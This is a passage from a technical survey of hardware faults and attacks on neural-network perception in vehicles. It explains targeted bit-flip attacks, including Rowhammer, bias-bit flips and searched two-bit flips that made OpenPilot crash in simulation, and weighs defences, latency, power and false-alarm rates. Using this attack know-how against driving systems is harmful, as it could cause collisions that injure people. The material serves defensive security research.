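Permanent faults are much harder for software to handle. If a multiply-accumulate unit has a stuck output bit, repeating the calculation on it gives the same wrong answer, so the software detects no error. The detector in *BRAUM* compares each output with the previous ten frames, so a wrong value that persists may come to look normal. Ranger would still clip values that are too large, but the clipped values would be wrong in every frame, and one faulty unit could affect many values. A second accelerator would reveal the fault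 because its results would differ. Neither Wan and colleagues nor Gan and colleagues tested permanent faults, so their results are a weak argument against duplicating perception hardware to detect them.

A brief fault in a stored weight can affect many frames, since standard error-correcting memory can repair only one flipped bit in each group it protects. Yuan and Kurdahi's tests with missing camera frames show that repeated perception failures affect driving. When the system lost 10% of its frames, it completed 94% of drives behind another vehicle and 89% of sharp turns, but only 55% of overtaking manoeuvres. At a loss of 1%, it completed 97% of overtaking manoeuvres. Missing frames differ from wrong calculations, but both can leave the planner without current information.

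The tolerance Gan and colleagues measured also depends on lidar. A car with only cameras has no second set of objects to compare and no lidar points to add to the map. Even with lidar, a fault in a shared accelerator could corrupt both detectors at once. Gan and colleagues do not claim that their figures apply to other driving software, but they expect perception in Baidu's Apollo, which combines three kinds of sensor, to be even more tolerant.

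End-to-end driving networks remove much of this safety margin. In the steering models that Chen and colleagues tested, between a fifth and a quarter of injected faults caused large steering errors because no later software checked the network's output against other evidence. Autoware's perception networks may be no more reliable than these models, but the software around them absorbs their mistakes. If a network steers the car directly, a designer would have to protect that network as carefully as *VAP* protects planning and control.

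## Experiments with deliberately corrupted memory

An attacker who chooses which bits to flip can do more damage than random errors, which mostly hit bits that hardly matter. *BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier attack on the classifier ResNet-18 in which flipping 13 of 93 million stored bits reduced accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%.

### Why a few chosen flips do so much damage

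The damage from a flipped bit depends on the bit's position within its number and on the number's role in the network. A model converted to 8 bits still stores a few values at higher precision, chiefly its biases, the constants that each layer adds to its weighted sums. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single random flip in one of ResNet-18's high-precision values reduced accuracy by a median of 75 percentage points, while the median effect of a flip in an 8-bit weight was zero.

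A single bit flip in a filter's bias can outweigh everything else the filter adds up. Suppose a filter sums 576 products of 8-bit numbers. Each product is at most 128 × 128 = 16,384, so the sum cannot exceed about 9.4 million. The bias is a 32-bit number, and flipping its second-highest bit changes it by about 1.07 billion, more than 100 times the largest possible sum. The accelerator adds the same bias at every position in the image, so one flip corrupts a whole channel in every frame.

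The 8-bit weights make up as much as 99.8% of the stored bits in the convolutional networks that Abumandour and colleagues tested. At that share, only one random bit flip in 500 would hit a high-precision value, which is why 8-bit models look sturdy in tests with random errors.

### What access an attacker needs

The best-known way to flip bits from software is Rowhammer, which rapidly and repeatedly accesses the memory rows next to the target bits. The attacker's program has to run on the same computer as the model, and the memory must contain cells that flip easily. An attacker with physical access could instead use a laser or disturb the supply voltage.

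Most earlier attacks also required the model's exact weights and some test data, because the attacker calculated in advance which bits would do the most damage. The plan fails if those bits are not in vulnerable memory cells, or if the owner retrains the model. The attack that Abumandour and colleagues published in November 2026 needs neither weights nor data. It targets the high-precision values as a group, and the flip can be anywhere among them. The attacker still has to know the model's architecture, but researchers have recovered architectures from side effects such as timing.

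On a server with standard Rowhammer protection in its memory, the attack brought the median accuracy of ten models (six convolutional networks and four language models) to within 2.2 percentage points of random guessing. The server's memory was fairly vulnerable, with about 37 flippable bits per million. In simulations with only one flippable bit per 100 million, the attack still succeeded in up to 84% of runs, while three earlier attacks always failed.

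Ranger's clipping did not lower the success rate. An 8-bit model's arithmetic already clips activations to almost the same limits, and a flipped bias can hold a channel at its limit for every image.

Keeping a model's weights secret is therefore weak protection, but the experiment does not show that an attacker could do the same to a car. Hostile software would first have to run on the driving computer and share memory with the perception model. Rowhammer would also be unable to corrupt values that stay in the accelerator's on-chip memory.

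*AI's hidden attack surface* (Osborne, 2026) describes an experiment at the University of Toronto in which flipping one bit in GPU memory reduced a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. This is a serious concern for data centres, where strangers may run programs on shared hardware. The result may not apply to cars, because a car's driving computer normally doesn't run strangers' programs and its memory may be more or less vulnerable than the GPU's.

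### Two flipped bits in a driver-assistance system

*Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines how corrupted weights affect driving. The researchers connected OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system in production use, to the driving simulator CARLA. They then flipped two bits in OpenPilot's neural network, which predicts the lane, the vehicle ahead and the car's own path. Because there are billions of possible pairs, they used a search to find ones that pushed the predicted path in a particular direction, such as to the right or towards faster acceleration.

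Each run lasted up to 60 seconds and began with the car travelling at 35 mph (56 km/h), 50 metres behind another vehicle. The car then had to follow a curve, slow down, stop for an obstacle or react to a vehicle cutting in. The table gives the share of runs with each outcome:

| Bits flipped | Moment | Too close to vehicle ahead | Lane departure | Collision | Time to hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
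| None | – | 0% | 1% | 0% | – |
| Two at random | Random | 0.5% | 1% | 0% | 13.9 s |
| Two at random in the 20 most influential weights | Random | 3% | 1% | 3% | 12.8 s |
| Two found by the search | Random | 31% | 68% | 80.5% | 6.5 s |
| Two found by the search | Dangerous situation | 42.3% | 76% | 85.5% | 3.6 s |

Timing matters because a wrong command is harmful only in some situations. Sudden acceleration may do little harm on an empty road but can cause a crash behind a slower car. The researchers therefore triggered acceleration faults when the car was closing in on the vehicle ahead and the gap had fallen below a limit such as 2.5 seconds, which is about 39 metres at 35 mph. They triggered steering faults when the car was already near the edge of its lane.

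Choosing when to flip bits raised the collision rate by only five percentage points, while choosing which bits to flip raised it from almost nothing to 80.5%. This probably understates the importance of timing, because the random moments all fell between 20 and 40 seconds into the run, when the car was already moving fast and close to the vehicle ahead. The comparison between bits is also uneven, because the two random methods flipped only sign bits, whereas the search could choose exponent bits, which can change a weight far more.

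Steering faults were the most dangerous. Faults that steered the car to the right made it leave its lane in every run, after 1.3 seconds on average, which would give a supervising driver little time to react. These faults caused a side collision in 87.5% of runs. Acceleration faults caused a forward collision in 44% of runs, and in 27.5% of runs on a newer version of OpenPilot with a redesigned network, which was tested in two scenarios.

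Zhao and colleagues chose double flips because standard error-correcting memory cannot repair two flipped bits in the same group. However, their search picks the bits one at a time and does not require both to be in the same group. The memory repairs both bits if they are in different groups, and otherwise it still detects the error, so the car could reload the model. The collision rates therefore apply to a car whose memory has no error correction, or whose software does not respond to detected errors.

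### Error-correcting memory and cryptographic checks

An attacker who can place three or more flips in one group may get past standard error correction altogether. Stronger codes can correct more flips but need more memory. A common family of codes needs up to about t × log₂ n extra bits to correct t flips in a block of n bits. For 64 bits of data, this is roughly 7 extra bits per flip, so correcting four flips would increase memory use by about 44%.

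A cryptographic check detects changes but does not repair them. The accelerator computes a short authentication code from a block of data and a secret key, then stores the code. When it reads the block again, it recomputes the code and compares the two. An attacker who changes the block cannot work out the matching code without the key. But an 8-byte code for every 64 bytes of data adds 12.5% to memory traffic.

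*SeDA* (Xuan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reduces this traffic by using the bitwise operation XOR to combine the codes of all blocks in a layer into one code, which is small enough to keep on the chip. XOR gives the same result in any order, so an attacker could swap two blocks unnoticed if the codes covered only their contents. SeDA therefore includes each block's address, layer and position in the calculation.

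Xuan and colleagues simulated an accelerator modelled on a phone chip, running 13 networks, including two object detectors. SeDA increased memory traffic by 0.03% and had almost no effect on speed. An earlier design with one code for every 64 bytes increased traffic by 12.6% and was 11% slower than an unprotected accelerator.

The check covers a whole layer, so the accelerator may already have used corrupted weights by the time the check finds the error. The accelerator would then have to withhold the result, and the car would lose at least one frame while reloading a clean copy of the model. The check catches practically any change, however small its effect, and covers biases as well as weights if the designer includes them. It does not catch arithmetic errors, because SeDA assumes that the accelerator works correctly.

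### Guarding or hiding the sensitive values

Checking only the most sensitive weights would add even less overhead, but the designer has to know which ones they are. According to Abumandour and colleagues, most defences against bit-flip attacks protect only the weights, not the biases. Their results suggest that a designer could keep a model's high-precision values on the chip or protect them with a strong code. If those values make up 0.2% of a model with 11 million 8-bit weights, they take up only about 22 kilobytes.

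*Secure and Private Machine Learning in Hardware* (Ganesan, 2024) presents FARO as a way to secure a model's crucial weights. FARO protects them from theft rather than corruption. An attacker can reconstruct the weights by recording the power a small processor draws over many runs, provided the processor performs its operations in the same order each time. FARO adds a circuit that shuffles the order, which increases chip area, running time and power by less than 5% each. It cannot prevent or detect a bit flip. It might hinder attacks that require the exact weights to plan the flips, but not the one by Abumandour and colleagues.

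Yan, Qiu and Zhang (2025), in *ObfusBFA*, hide the sensitive bits by moving them. Each time the model loads, their software inserts dummy layers that pass their input on unchanged and dummy neurons with all-zero weights. These additions don't change the model's output, but they shift its weights to different memory addresses, so an attacker who targets a known position hits a more or less random bit.

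In one test, flipping 30 chosen bits reduced a traffic sign classifier's accuracy from 84.3% to 18.1%. With the dummy operations in place, accuracy was 84.4%. Yan and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the method and flipped a wider range of bits around each target. In the worst case, one network's accuracy fell from 84.4% to 75.1%. The dummy operations made a small classifier take 6.6% longer to run.

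The method relies on random bit flips being almost harmless, which is true of 8-bit weights but not of biases. Abumandour and colleagues therefore expect their attack to work against the method, but they did not test this. The dummy layers might still make the biases harder to find.

### How BARE-AI monitors a network

Another approach looks for the effects of a flip instead of the flip itself. In BARE-AI, small counters in the accelerator record statistics about each layer's activations, and a detector compares them with those of the uncorrupted model:

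| Statistic | What it describes |
|---|---|
| Mean and variance | Average activation and how widely activations vary |
| Sparsity | Share of activations close to zero |
| Entropy | How evenly activations spread over their range |
| Energy | Sum of the squared activations |
| Skewness and kurtosis | Lopsidedness, and how common extreme values are |
| Cosine drift | How far the pattern of activations differs from a stored reference |
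| Spectral shift | Change in how quickly activations vary from one to the next |

If the detector raises an alarm, the system looks for the damaged layer. For each layer, it computes an activation shift index, the average relative change in its k statistics:

index = (1/k) · Σ |current − clean| / |clean|

The published formula also adds a small constant to prevent division by zero. If sparsity falls from 0.5 to 0.3 and kurtosis rises from 3 to 9, the relative changes are 0.4 and 2, and the index for these two statistics is 1.2. The system subtracts the layer's usual index from this value and flags the layer if the result is more than two standard deviations above the mean.

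This rule could miss widespread damage. If the mean and standard deviation are calculated from the layers of the same run, and several layers shift by the same amount while the rest stay normal, the rule flags the shifted layers only if they make up less than a fifth of all layers. An error in an early layer can easily disturb many later ones.

To repair a flagged layer, the system computes how many standard deviations each weight w is from the layer's clean mean:

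z = (w − mean) / standard deviation

The repair computes each weight's z, the number of standard deviations it lies from the mean, and replaces the weight with the mean if z is unusually large, positive or negative. Suppose the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 0.05. If a bit flip turns a weight of 0.04 into several billion, the repair sets it to 0, which is close to the original. But if a flip turns 0.15 into −0.15, z changes only from 3 to −3, and the repair cannot distinguish the corrupted weight from a genuine weight of −0.15.

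### How well BARE-AI detects and repairs damage

Rahaman and colleagues report that the detector was 95% to 98% accurate for flips in the exponent of a floating-point weight and 90% to 93% accurate for flips in the sign. It was 70% to 75% accurate for flips in the remaining bits, which usually do less harm. For three image classifiers converted to 8 bits, accuracy was 95% to 97%. When attackers tried to keep the statistics looking normal, it was still about 94%.

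These figures come from software that combined three large classifiers. The detector designed for the chip is a much smaller neural network, and the paper does not report its accuracy separately. The most informative features included the loss, which cannot be computed on the road because it requires the correct answer.

False alarms would be a problem in a car. In most tests, the rate was about 3% to 4%, or roughly one alarm per second at 30 frames a second. Activations also depend on the scene, so a tunnel or heavy snow might look like corruption. Rahaman and colleagues leave tests with such harmless changes to future work.

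Repair worked much better for some attacks than for others:

| Model and attack | Before | After attack | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 15 chosen flips | 69.8% | 0.1% | 67.4% |
| ViT-B (a vision transformer), 20 chosen flips | 85.0% | 25.0% | 81.0% |
| ResNet-18, 50 sign flips | 93.1% | 41.7% | 58.4% |
| ResNet-18, 100 sign flips | 93.1% | 29.3% | 46.9% |
| ViT-B, 100 sign flips | 81.2% | 24.9% | 41.8% |

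The paper summarises recovery for vision models as near clean, but this fits only the first two rows. The weak results for sign flips are to be expected from a repair that relies on z. The paper also gives a recovery accuracy of 94.1% for the ResNet-18 that the attack had reduced to 29.3%. This is higher than the undamaged model's accuracy, so the figure presumably measures something else.

### Does the cost stay the same?

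BARE-AI increased running time by 9% to 12%, energy by about 2.5% and chip area by less than 4%. With only 20 counters, the increase in running time fell to 6.3% and detection accuracy was 93.6%. The designers synthesised the monitoring circuits for a 28-nanometre process but estimated the size of the accelerator by scaling published figures for Eyeriss. A perception model that needs 15 milliseconds would take about 1.5 milliseconds longer with BARE-AI, which would fit easily into the Honda computer's latency budget.

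Rahaman and colleagues emphasise that this cost does not grow with the number of flips. They express it as

cost = α · L · K

where L is the number of layers, K the number of counters per layer and α the cost of one counter. The number of flips does not appear in the formula, whereas error-correcting memory needs more extra bits for every flip it has to correct. The claim is true of the monitoring circuits, although deeper networks need more of them. The counters for VGG-16 take up almost six times the area of those for AlexNet.

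An error-correcting code is guaranteed to repair up to a certain number of flips. BARE-AI has no such guarantee, and the repaired ResNet-18 was less accurate after 100 sign flips than after 50. Its repair step also examines every weight in each flagged layer, so it takes longer when the damage is widespread. SeDA's authentication codes add the same overhead for one flip or a thousand, and they don't depend on how a flip affects the network. BARE-AI would be more useful as an addition to these codes, since it might detect errors that arise inside the accelerator. After an alarm, reloading the model from permanent storage would be safer than estimating the lost weights.

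### Weaknesses of in-memory chips

Chips that compute inside the memory holding their weights would be harder to protect in these ways. SeDA checks exact bits as they travel to the accelerator. An analogue in-memory chip doesn't move its weights to an accelerator, and the conductances that store them vary slightly from one reading to the next, so an exact check would fail even without an attack.

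*Physical Security of Emerging AI Hardware Accelerators*, a doctoral dissertation (Sapui, 2026), shows that tolerance of noise does not make such hardware resistant to targeted physical attacks. In simulations of analogue in-memory chips, differences between devices affected power consumption in ways that could let an attacker recover the weights. The attacker has many chances to measure the weights because they stay in one place and take part in every calculation.

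Memory that keeps its contents without power has a further weakness, because restarting the computer does not remove errors. In experiments on real magnetic memory, Sapui used brief voltage disturbances to cause lasting errors in stored encryption keys. A neural network stored in such memory could suffer similar errors, though the experiments did not target one. Sorrentino, Picek and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Threats and Countermeasures in Neuromorphic Systems*, note that studies of such devices often report robustness without defining what an attacker knows or can access.

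*ARMOR-IMC* (Chowdhury, Zand and Salehi, 2026) addresses both manufacturing differences and power leakage. The design is unrelated to ARMOR, the pruning framework for radar classifiers. ARMOR-IMC uses magnetic memory cells with a thin insulating layer. If this layer is slightly too thin, reading a cell can draw enough current to flip the stored bit. An insider at the factory could cause such defects on purpose.

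The design divides each layer of the network into tiles of 32 by 32 cells. Before the chip goes into use, software simulates faults in one tile at a time to find where they reduce accuracy most. It then swaps the weights in the most damaged tile with those in a more tolerant tile of the same layer.

Chowdhury and colleagues simulated this with a small network for handwritten digits that was only 69% accurate without faults. When 90% of the bits in a tile of the last layer flipped, accuracy fell to 17%. Swapping raised it to 34%, still far below the near-baseline accuracy claimed in the paper's abstract. The last layer has only three tiles, so there are few places to move the weights. In the middle layer, one swap reduced accuracy from 61% to 58%.

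The second part of the design hides differences in power consumption. On average, the simulated chip drew between 4.60 and 4.68 watts, depending on the digit. An added circuit draws a random extra 0.2 to 0.4 watts during each calculation, which increases power consumption by 6.5% and makes the digits harder to tell apart.

An attacker could average this noise away, as with random defences against manipulated images. Averaging over 100 runs of the same image would reduce the noise's standard deviation from about 0.058 to about 0.006 watts, far less than the largest difference between digits. Chowdhury and colleagues did not carry out a power attack with or without the added noise, so their measurements do not show how much longer an attacker would need.

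## Speed, energy and cost on vehicle-class computers

The software that drives a car already takes up most of its computer's processing time, memory and cooling, so a defence has to fit into what remains. Studies of defence circuits usually compare a protected accelerator with an unprotected one. A carmaker also has to know how much the defence would delay the car's reactions, and whether software on the existing chip could do the same job.

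### The time budget

The Honda computer has a budget of 350 milliseconds to produce a path and takes 296 on average, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 4.1 metres. Human drivers typically take 600 to 700 milliseconds to react, according to *(hu)Man vs. Machine* (2026), and the car travels 8 to 10 metres in that time. The comparison slightly favours the computer because its figure excludes the time taken by the steering and brakes.

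*Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) argues that designers have to bound the whole delay from sensor to actuator. Planning for the average delay is unsafe and planning for the longest conceivable one is too pessimistic, so the paper recommends stating how likely the delay is to exceed a given value. But designers of defence circuits tend to report only an average slowdown. With DNNShield, the delay could exceed the budget on undecided images that need several extra passes.

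A small overrun can also cause a longer delay. An early version of the Honda software merged its results every 100 milliseconds, and Saito and colleagues found that one late branch could add a full interval to the total time. Their redesign merges data as soon as matching results arrive, but each step still has to finish within a 100-millisecond cycle.

Sign recognition has more time for a defence than the main perception model, which finds vehicles, lanes and free space. In the Honda computer, sign recognition runs on a second chip, outside the main chain, and its results join the others whenever they are ready. A slow defence for signs would therefore delay the sign reading but not the path. The 54 milliseconds that the computer has to spare on average limit defences for the main model.

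### Power, heat and range

The figures for power are much weaker than those for time. Peltonen (2026), in *From Smarter to Hungrier*, measured a Jetson AGX Orin, a common embedded computer, and collected estimates for production systems from company representatives and industry observers:

| System | Power | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Jetson AGX Orin | 35 W | Measured while storing sensor data, with no neural network running |
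| The same computer with lidar, stereo camera and two thermal cameras | 108 W | Measured |
| Tesla driving computers | 70–150 W | Estimate |
| Computing for robotaxi-level features | 800–1,000 W | Estimate |

An electric car uses about 15 to 20 kilowatt-hours per 100 km. At 100 km/h, it therefore draws an average of 15 to 20 kilowatts, so an extra kilowatt of computing raises consumption by 5% to 7%. At 50 km/h, the same trip takes twice as long, so the percentage increase doubles if the car otherwise uses the same energy per kilometre.

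Most defences would add far less. If a camera model draws 50 watts and a defence doubles its energy use, the extra 50 watts would shorten a range of 400 km by about 1 km at 100 km/h and by 2 to 3 km at 50 km/h, which few drivers would notice. A defence that doubled the energy use of a robotaxi's whole computer would reduce the range much more.

Heat is probably the tighter limit. *CeCaS Accelerator Design for Efficient Supercomputing in Automotive Systems* (Gutermann, Serdyuk and colleagues, 2026) describes accelerators for CeCaS, a German project with 29 partners that is developing a central car computer. Its chips have to meet strict limits on latency, energy and reliability in extreme temperatures. A chip slows itself down when it gets too hot, so a defence timed on a cool laboratory bench may take longer in a car that has been parked in the sun. The heat from running the defence could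 also slow the perception model.

The project's benchmarks also include synthetic networks that take images of up to 7,680 by 4,320 pixels, about 660 times as many pixels as the 224-by-224 images common in classification tests. An overhead measured on the small images may not hold for the large ones, because larger images produce intermediate results that take up more memory.

### From milliseconds to metres

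If a defence makes inference s times as long, the car travels an extra distance before it can react:

extra distance = speed × inference time × (s − 1)

DNNShield's prototype had an average slowdown of 1.53 to 2. For a model that needs 30 milliseconds, this adds 16 to 30 milliseconds, or 0.2 to 0.4 metres at 50 km/h. The table compares this with two software defences, AdROD by Wu and colleagues and PatchBlock by Chattopadhyay and colleagues:

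| Defence | Extra time per frame | At 50 km/h | At 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNNShield, with a 30 ms model | 16–30 ms | 0.2–0.4 m | 0.4–0.8 m |
| AdROD on demand, no attack | 0.4 ms | under 1 cm | about 1 cm |
| AdROD on demand, average during an attack | 61 ms | 0.8 m | 1.7 m |
| AdROD, all ten detectors | 181 ms | 2.5 m | 5.0 m |
| PatchBlock on a Jetson Orin | 782 ms | 10.9 m | 21.7 m |

A few decimetres can decide whether a car touches a pedestrian, but they are small compared with the 4.1 metres that the unprotected Honda computer already needs. Longer delays also make a car harder to control. *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that simulated cars completed at least 92% of routes with up to 100 milliseconds of added delay. Collisions rose sharply at 150 milliseconds, and at 200 milliseconds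 the cars completed at most 8% of routes and collided in at least 83% of runs.

*SWIFT* (2026) reports a gentler decline. Its driving system succeeded in 372 of 660 simulated runs without added delay, 344 with a delay of 100 milliseconds, 110 with 500 milliseconds and 6 with 1,000 milliseconds. The experiment probably overstates the effect of delay alone, because the planner also made decisions less often as the delay grew.

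These thresholds do not transfer directly to other cars. The Honda still drives although its computer takes 296 milliseconds, presumably because each path covers the next five seconds and the controller can follow it while the computer prepares the next one. Even so, the simulations suggest that many systems can tolerate an extra 30 milliseconds but may not tolerate an extra 181.

Timing only the model can make a system look fast enough when it is too slow. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested a large driving model called DriveVA in a real vehicle with a deadline of 1.2 seconds. The model met the deadline on inference time, but the median delay from the newest camera frame to the finished plan was 1.50 seconds, because it also took time to get data to the model and the plan out of it. A defence that meets its deadline on inference time therefore still needs a test in the complete system,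 though one that misses it is already too slow.

Changing the same surrounding software can also free up time. *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) replaced the software that passes messages between programs in a full-size vehicle running Autoware with seven cameras and a lidar. Based on measurements and estimates, the paper reports an average saving of 232 milliseconds, more than four times the spare time on the Honda computer. A carmaker whose software wastes that much time could use the saving to run a defence without a new chip.

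### Why most alarms would be false

A camera running at 30 frames a second produces 108,000 frames an hour, so a false-positive rate of 1% means 1,080 genuine frames are wrongly flagged every hour. At DNNShield's rate of 6%, the total would be 6,480. Sali and colleagues describe a Tesla system with up to eight cameras. With eight cameras at the same frame rate, a 1% false-positive rate would mean 8,640 wrongly flagged frames an hour.

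Attacks are presumably very rare, and this makes nearly every alarm false. Let a be the share of frames that someone has manipulated, d the share of these that the detector catches, and f the false-positive rate. The chance that a flagged frame is really an attack is

d·a / (d·a + f·(1 − a))

Suppose a car meets one manipulated sign in 1,000 hours of driving and sees it in 60 of the 108 million frames that one camera delivers in that time. A detector that catches 90% of attacked frames and wrongly flags 1% of the others would raise 54 true alarms and about 1.08 million false ones, or one true alarm for every 20,000 false ones. Catching every attacked frame would barely change this ratio, so improving it substantially would require a much lower false-positive rate.

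The usual remedy is to wait for several flagged frames in a row. If errors in successive frames were independent, three false flags in a row would occur with a probability of one in a million at any given frame, or about once in nine hours. Waiting for two more frames takes 67 milliseconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 0.9 metres.

But successive frames show almost the same scene, and a shadow that confuses the detector once will probably confuse it again. Suppose each false flag has a 90% chance of being followed by another. The 1,080 false flags would then come in about 108 runs averaging ten frames each, and 81% of the runs would last at least three frames. The car would get about 87 false alarms an hour instead of one in nine hours. Designers mostly measured false positives on unrelated single images, so their results do not show which case is closer to the truth.

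A low false-positive rate is also hard to demonstrate with a small test. Bouhlal and Brust, in *Multi-Layer Adversarial Detection for Ship Segmentation on NVIDIA Jetson Orin*, trained a separate detector for each kind of manipulation, using simple image statistics such as texture and frequency content. The detector for FGSM attacks caught 2,994 of 3,000 manipulated satellite images and wrongly flagged 14 of 3,000 clean ones. That is excellent by the field's standards, but the same rate would produce about 500 false flags an hour on a car's camera. The detector for one kind of heavy pixel noise had no false positives, but a true rate of 0.1%, or 108 an hour, would still give that result about one time in 20 in a test of that size.

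Bouhlal and Brust also tried to detect attacks from the Jetson's power, temperature and processor readings, but did no better than guessing. Paul and Zuzak had detected nearly every attack from the power consumption of two microcontrollers. The Jetson's readings cover the whole device and come only every 10 milliseconds, so background programs may have hidden the signal. A sensor on the accelerator might detect attacks better.

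### PatchBlock is too slow for every frame

PatchBlock examines overlapping squares of about 50 pixels and simplifies the 1% whose statistics stand out most. The published times cover only this cleaning step, and the perception model's own time comes on top:

| Computer | Cleaning, 224 × 224 pixels | ResNet-50 model, same image | Cleaning, 416 × 416 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 74 ms | 18 ms | 326 ms |
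| Jetson Orin | 204 ms | 61 ms | 782 ms |
| Jetson Orin Nano | 318 ms | 72 ms | 1,384 ms |

The right-hand column comes from a pedestrian detection test. Chattopadhyay and colleagues state that the times for the smaller images are per image. The larger images have 3.4 times as many pixels and took 3.8 to 4.4 times as long, so their times are almost certainly per image too.

The computer's general-purpose cores can clean the next image while the graphics processor works on the current one, but this doesn't shorten the delay that cleaning adds to each image. A Jetson Orin takes 782 milliseconds to clean one image, which limits it to about 1.3 frames a second. Chattopadhyay and colleagues suggest processing two to four images as a batch. Even if cleaning four images took no longer than cleaning one, the computer would handle only about five frames a second, and each image would still be delayed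 by 782 milliseconds.

Energy use is also a problem. The paper reports 15.8 joules per batch, compared with 48.9 for Jedi, an older patch defence. With two to four images in a batch, cleaning 30 frames a second would take roughly 120 to 240 watts, several times the power Peltonen measured for a whole Jetson AGX Orin. The first Honda design saturated the general-purpose cores on its main chip even without a defence.

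The evidence for protection is also weaker than it appears. In the pedestrian test, cleaning raised the score from 14.28% to 92.86%, or from 2/14 to 13/14, which suggests a very small sample. A dedicated circuit for this kind of cleaning could be useful because it could examine many squares at once, but building one would first require better evidence that the method works on road scenes.

### A fresh detector for every frame

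AdROD is a stronger competitor for a new chip. It uses a hypernetwork, a network whose output is the weights of another network. From a set of random numbers, the hypernetwork generates a new variant of the object detector, and an attacker cannot know in advance which variant the car will use. Generating every weight would need a hypernetwork with 635 million parameters, so Wu and colleagues generate only a small change to the existing weights W:

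W′ = W + B·A

B and A are narrow matrices. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, W has 262,144 weights, while a B with four columns and an A with four rows have 4,096 in total. This shrinks the hypernetwork to about 10 million parameters.

The software also shuffles the pixels within small blocks of the image, because varying the weights was not enough to stop patches. The same random numbers determine the shuffle and the weights, and each detector variant is trained on images shuffled in its own way. A stop-sign patch succeeded in 61% of images against varied weights alone, 50% against shuffling alone and 20% against both.

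In its always-on mode, AdROD runs ten variants on every frame. This takes 13.1 times as long as the plain detector and leaves a Jetson AGX Xavier with 5.4 frames a second. Once a tracked object has vanished, the on-demand mode runs one variant after another until it finds the object again. If it needs k variants, a frame takes

(1.21k + 1.03) × the plain detector's time

During an attack, a frame takes 5.08 times as long on average, which corresponds to between three and four variants. If none of the ten variants finds the object, the frame takes 13.1 times as long, or about 196 milliseconds. This happens when the attack defeats every variant or when there was no object to find, so a designer who plans for the average would underestimate how long some false activations take.

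In the outdoor test, the attack succeeded more often the longer the software waited before starting the variants. It succeeded in 3.3% of frames when the defence started after one missed frame, 5.8% after three and 7.9% after five. However, starting after one missed frame triggered the defence at almost every brief lapse of the detector. A false activation uses computing time but does not make the car brake, so false alarms matter far less for AdROD than for a detector that discards frames. AdROD's main weakness is that it does not protect a sign that the patch hides from the first moment, because the software never starts to track that sign.

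Adversarial training is still hard to beat for the types of object it covers. Patches on stop signs fooled a detector trained against them in 9% to 19% of images, compared with 15% to 22% for AdROD's always-on mode, and the trained detector ran at full speed. On cars, which the training had not covered, patches fooled it in 50% to 61% of images, compared with 25% to 29% for AdROD. Both methods lowered accuracy on ordinary images by about two points.

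Wu and colleagues also attacked AdROD using knowledge of its hypernetwork, which raised the success rate only from 19.5% to at most 25.7%. However, their attack may have been too weak. Optimising the patch against ten variants instead of two made it less effective, even against the plain detector, where its success rate dropped from 62% to 22%. More variants should give the attacker a better estimate of the average, so this drop suggests that the optimisation had not finished.

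### Vision-language models

A carmaker could also replace the perception model with one that is harder to fool. MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks*, tested vision-language models, large networks that take an image and a question and answer in words. They trained six of these on traffic signs, lane centring and vehicle detection, without adversarial examples, then tried three published attacks: shadows on signs, dirty-looking road patches and camouflage patterns on cars. The results for signs, with two of the six models, were:

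| Model | Ordinary signs | Signs with adversarial shadows |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 classifier | 95% | 56% |
| The same, after adversarial training | 74% | 69% |
| Small vision transformer | 96% | 23% |
| The same, after adversarial training | 68% | 60% |
| LLaVA-7B (vision-language) | 96% | 80% |
| NVILA-8B (vision-language) | 99% | 86% |

NVILA-8B lost less than one percentage point under the other two attacks. A single copy trained on all three tasks did even better on shadowed signs, at 91%, and saved the memory that two more copies would have used.

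These were black-box attacks of kinds developed against conventional networks. MohajerAnsari and colleagues did not try a white-box attack on the vision-language models, so the results show that known attacks transfer poorly to these models, which is weaker than showing that they are robust. The lane and vehicle images also came from a simulator, and the lane task had only three answers (straight, left or right).

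LLaVA-7B took 851 milliseconds per answer on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor, and a car at 50 km/h travels 11.8 metres in that time. NVILA, from late 2024, cut this to 80 milliseconds, although the paper does not name the processor for that figure. Converting LLaVA-7B to lower precision, the usual way to speed up a network, slowed it to 2.2 seconds at 8 bits and 11.7 seconds at 4 bits. The processor may have spent the extra time converting numbers between formats, which a chip with suitable low-precision arithmetic could avoid.

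Memory is another obstacle, because the six models take up between 6 and 26 gigabytes. NVILA-8B would fill 15 of the 24 gigabytes that each of the Honda computer's two general-purpose chips has for all its programs. A language model also rereads most of its weights for every word or part of a word it produces. At an assumed 200 gigabytes a second, reading NVILA-8B's weights once would take 76 milliseconds, so an answer of several words would take a few tenths of a second.

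Such a model might still work as a second check on signs, similar to the parallel arrangement that MohajerAnsari and colleagues propose. Sign recognition can run outside the main chain, and a sign usually stays in view long enough for one slow check. The car would need a rule for handling disagreements between the two models, and each disagreement over a genuine sign would be another false alarm.

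### A defence circuit or a larger model

A designer with room for extra silicon could use it for a defence circuit or for more multiply-accumulate units. On area alone, the defence circuit looks like a good use of the space. Ptolemy adds 5.2% to the chip's area, and the same area would hold at most a few percent more multiply-accumulate units, too few to run a noticeably larger model in the car.

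DNNShield's circuit takes up very little area, but its extra passes take time. In the same total time, the unmodified accelerator could run a model with roughly 1.5 to 2 times as many operations. The developer could train that model on adversarial examples and use its extra capacity to recover some of the accuracy lost through such training. The larger model would also help in every frame, while a detector helps only during an attack.

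However, more operations do not always take proportionally more time. Gutermann and colleagues found that two popular compact networks, EfficientNet and MobileNet, used only 2.83% and 3.14% of their accelerator's arithmetic capacity. These networks split their calculations into small pieces that leave most of the arithmetic units idle, so adding units would hardly speed them up. Redesigning either network to use 6% of the capacity would roughly halve its running time, enough to offset the time taken by DNNShield's extra pass without new hardware.

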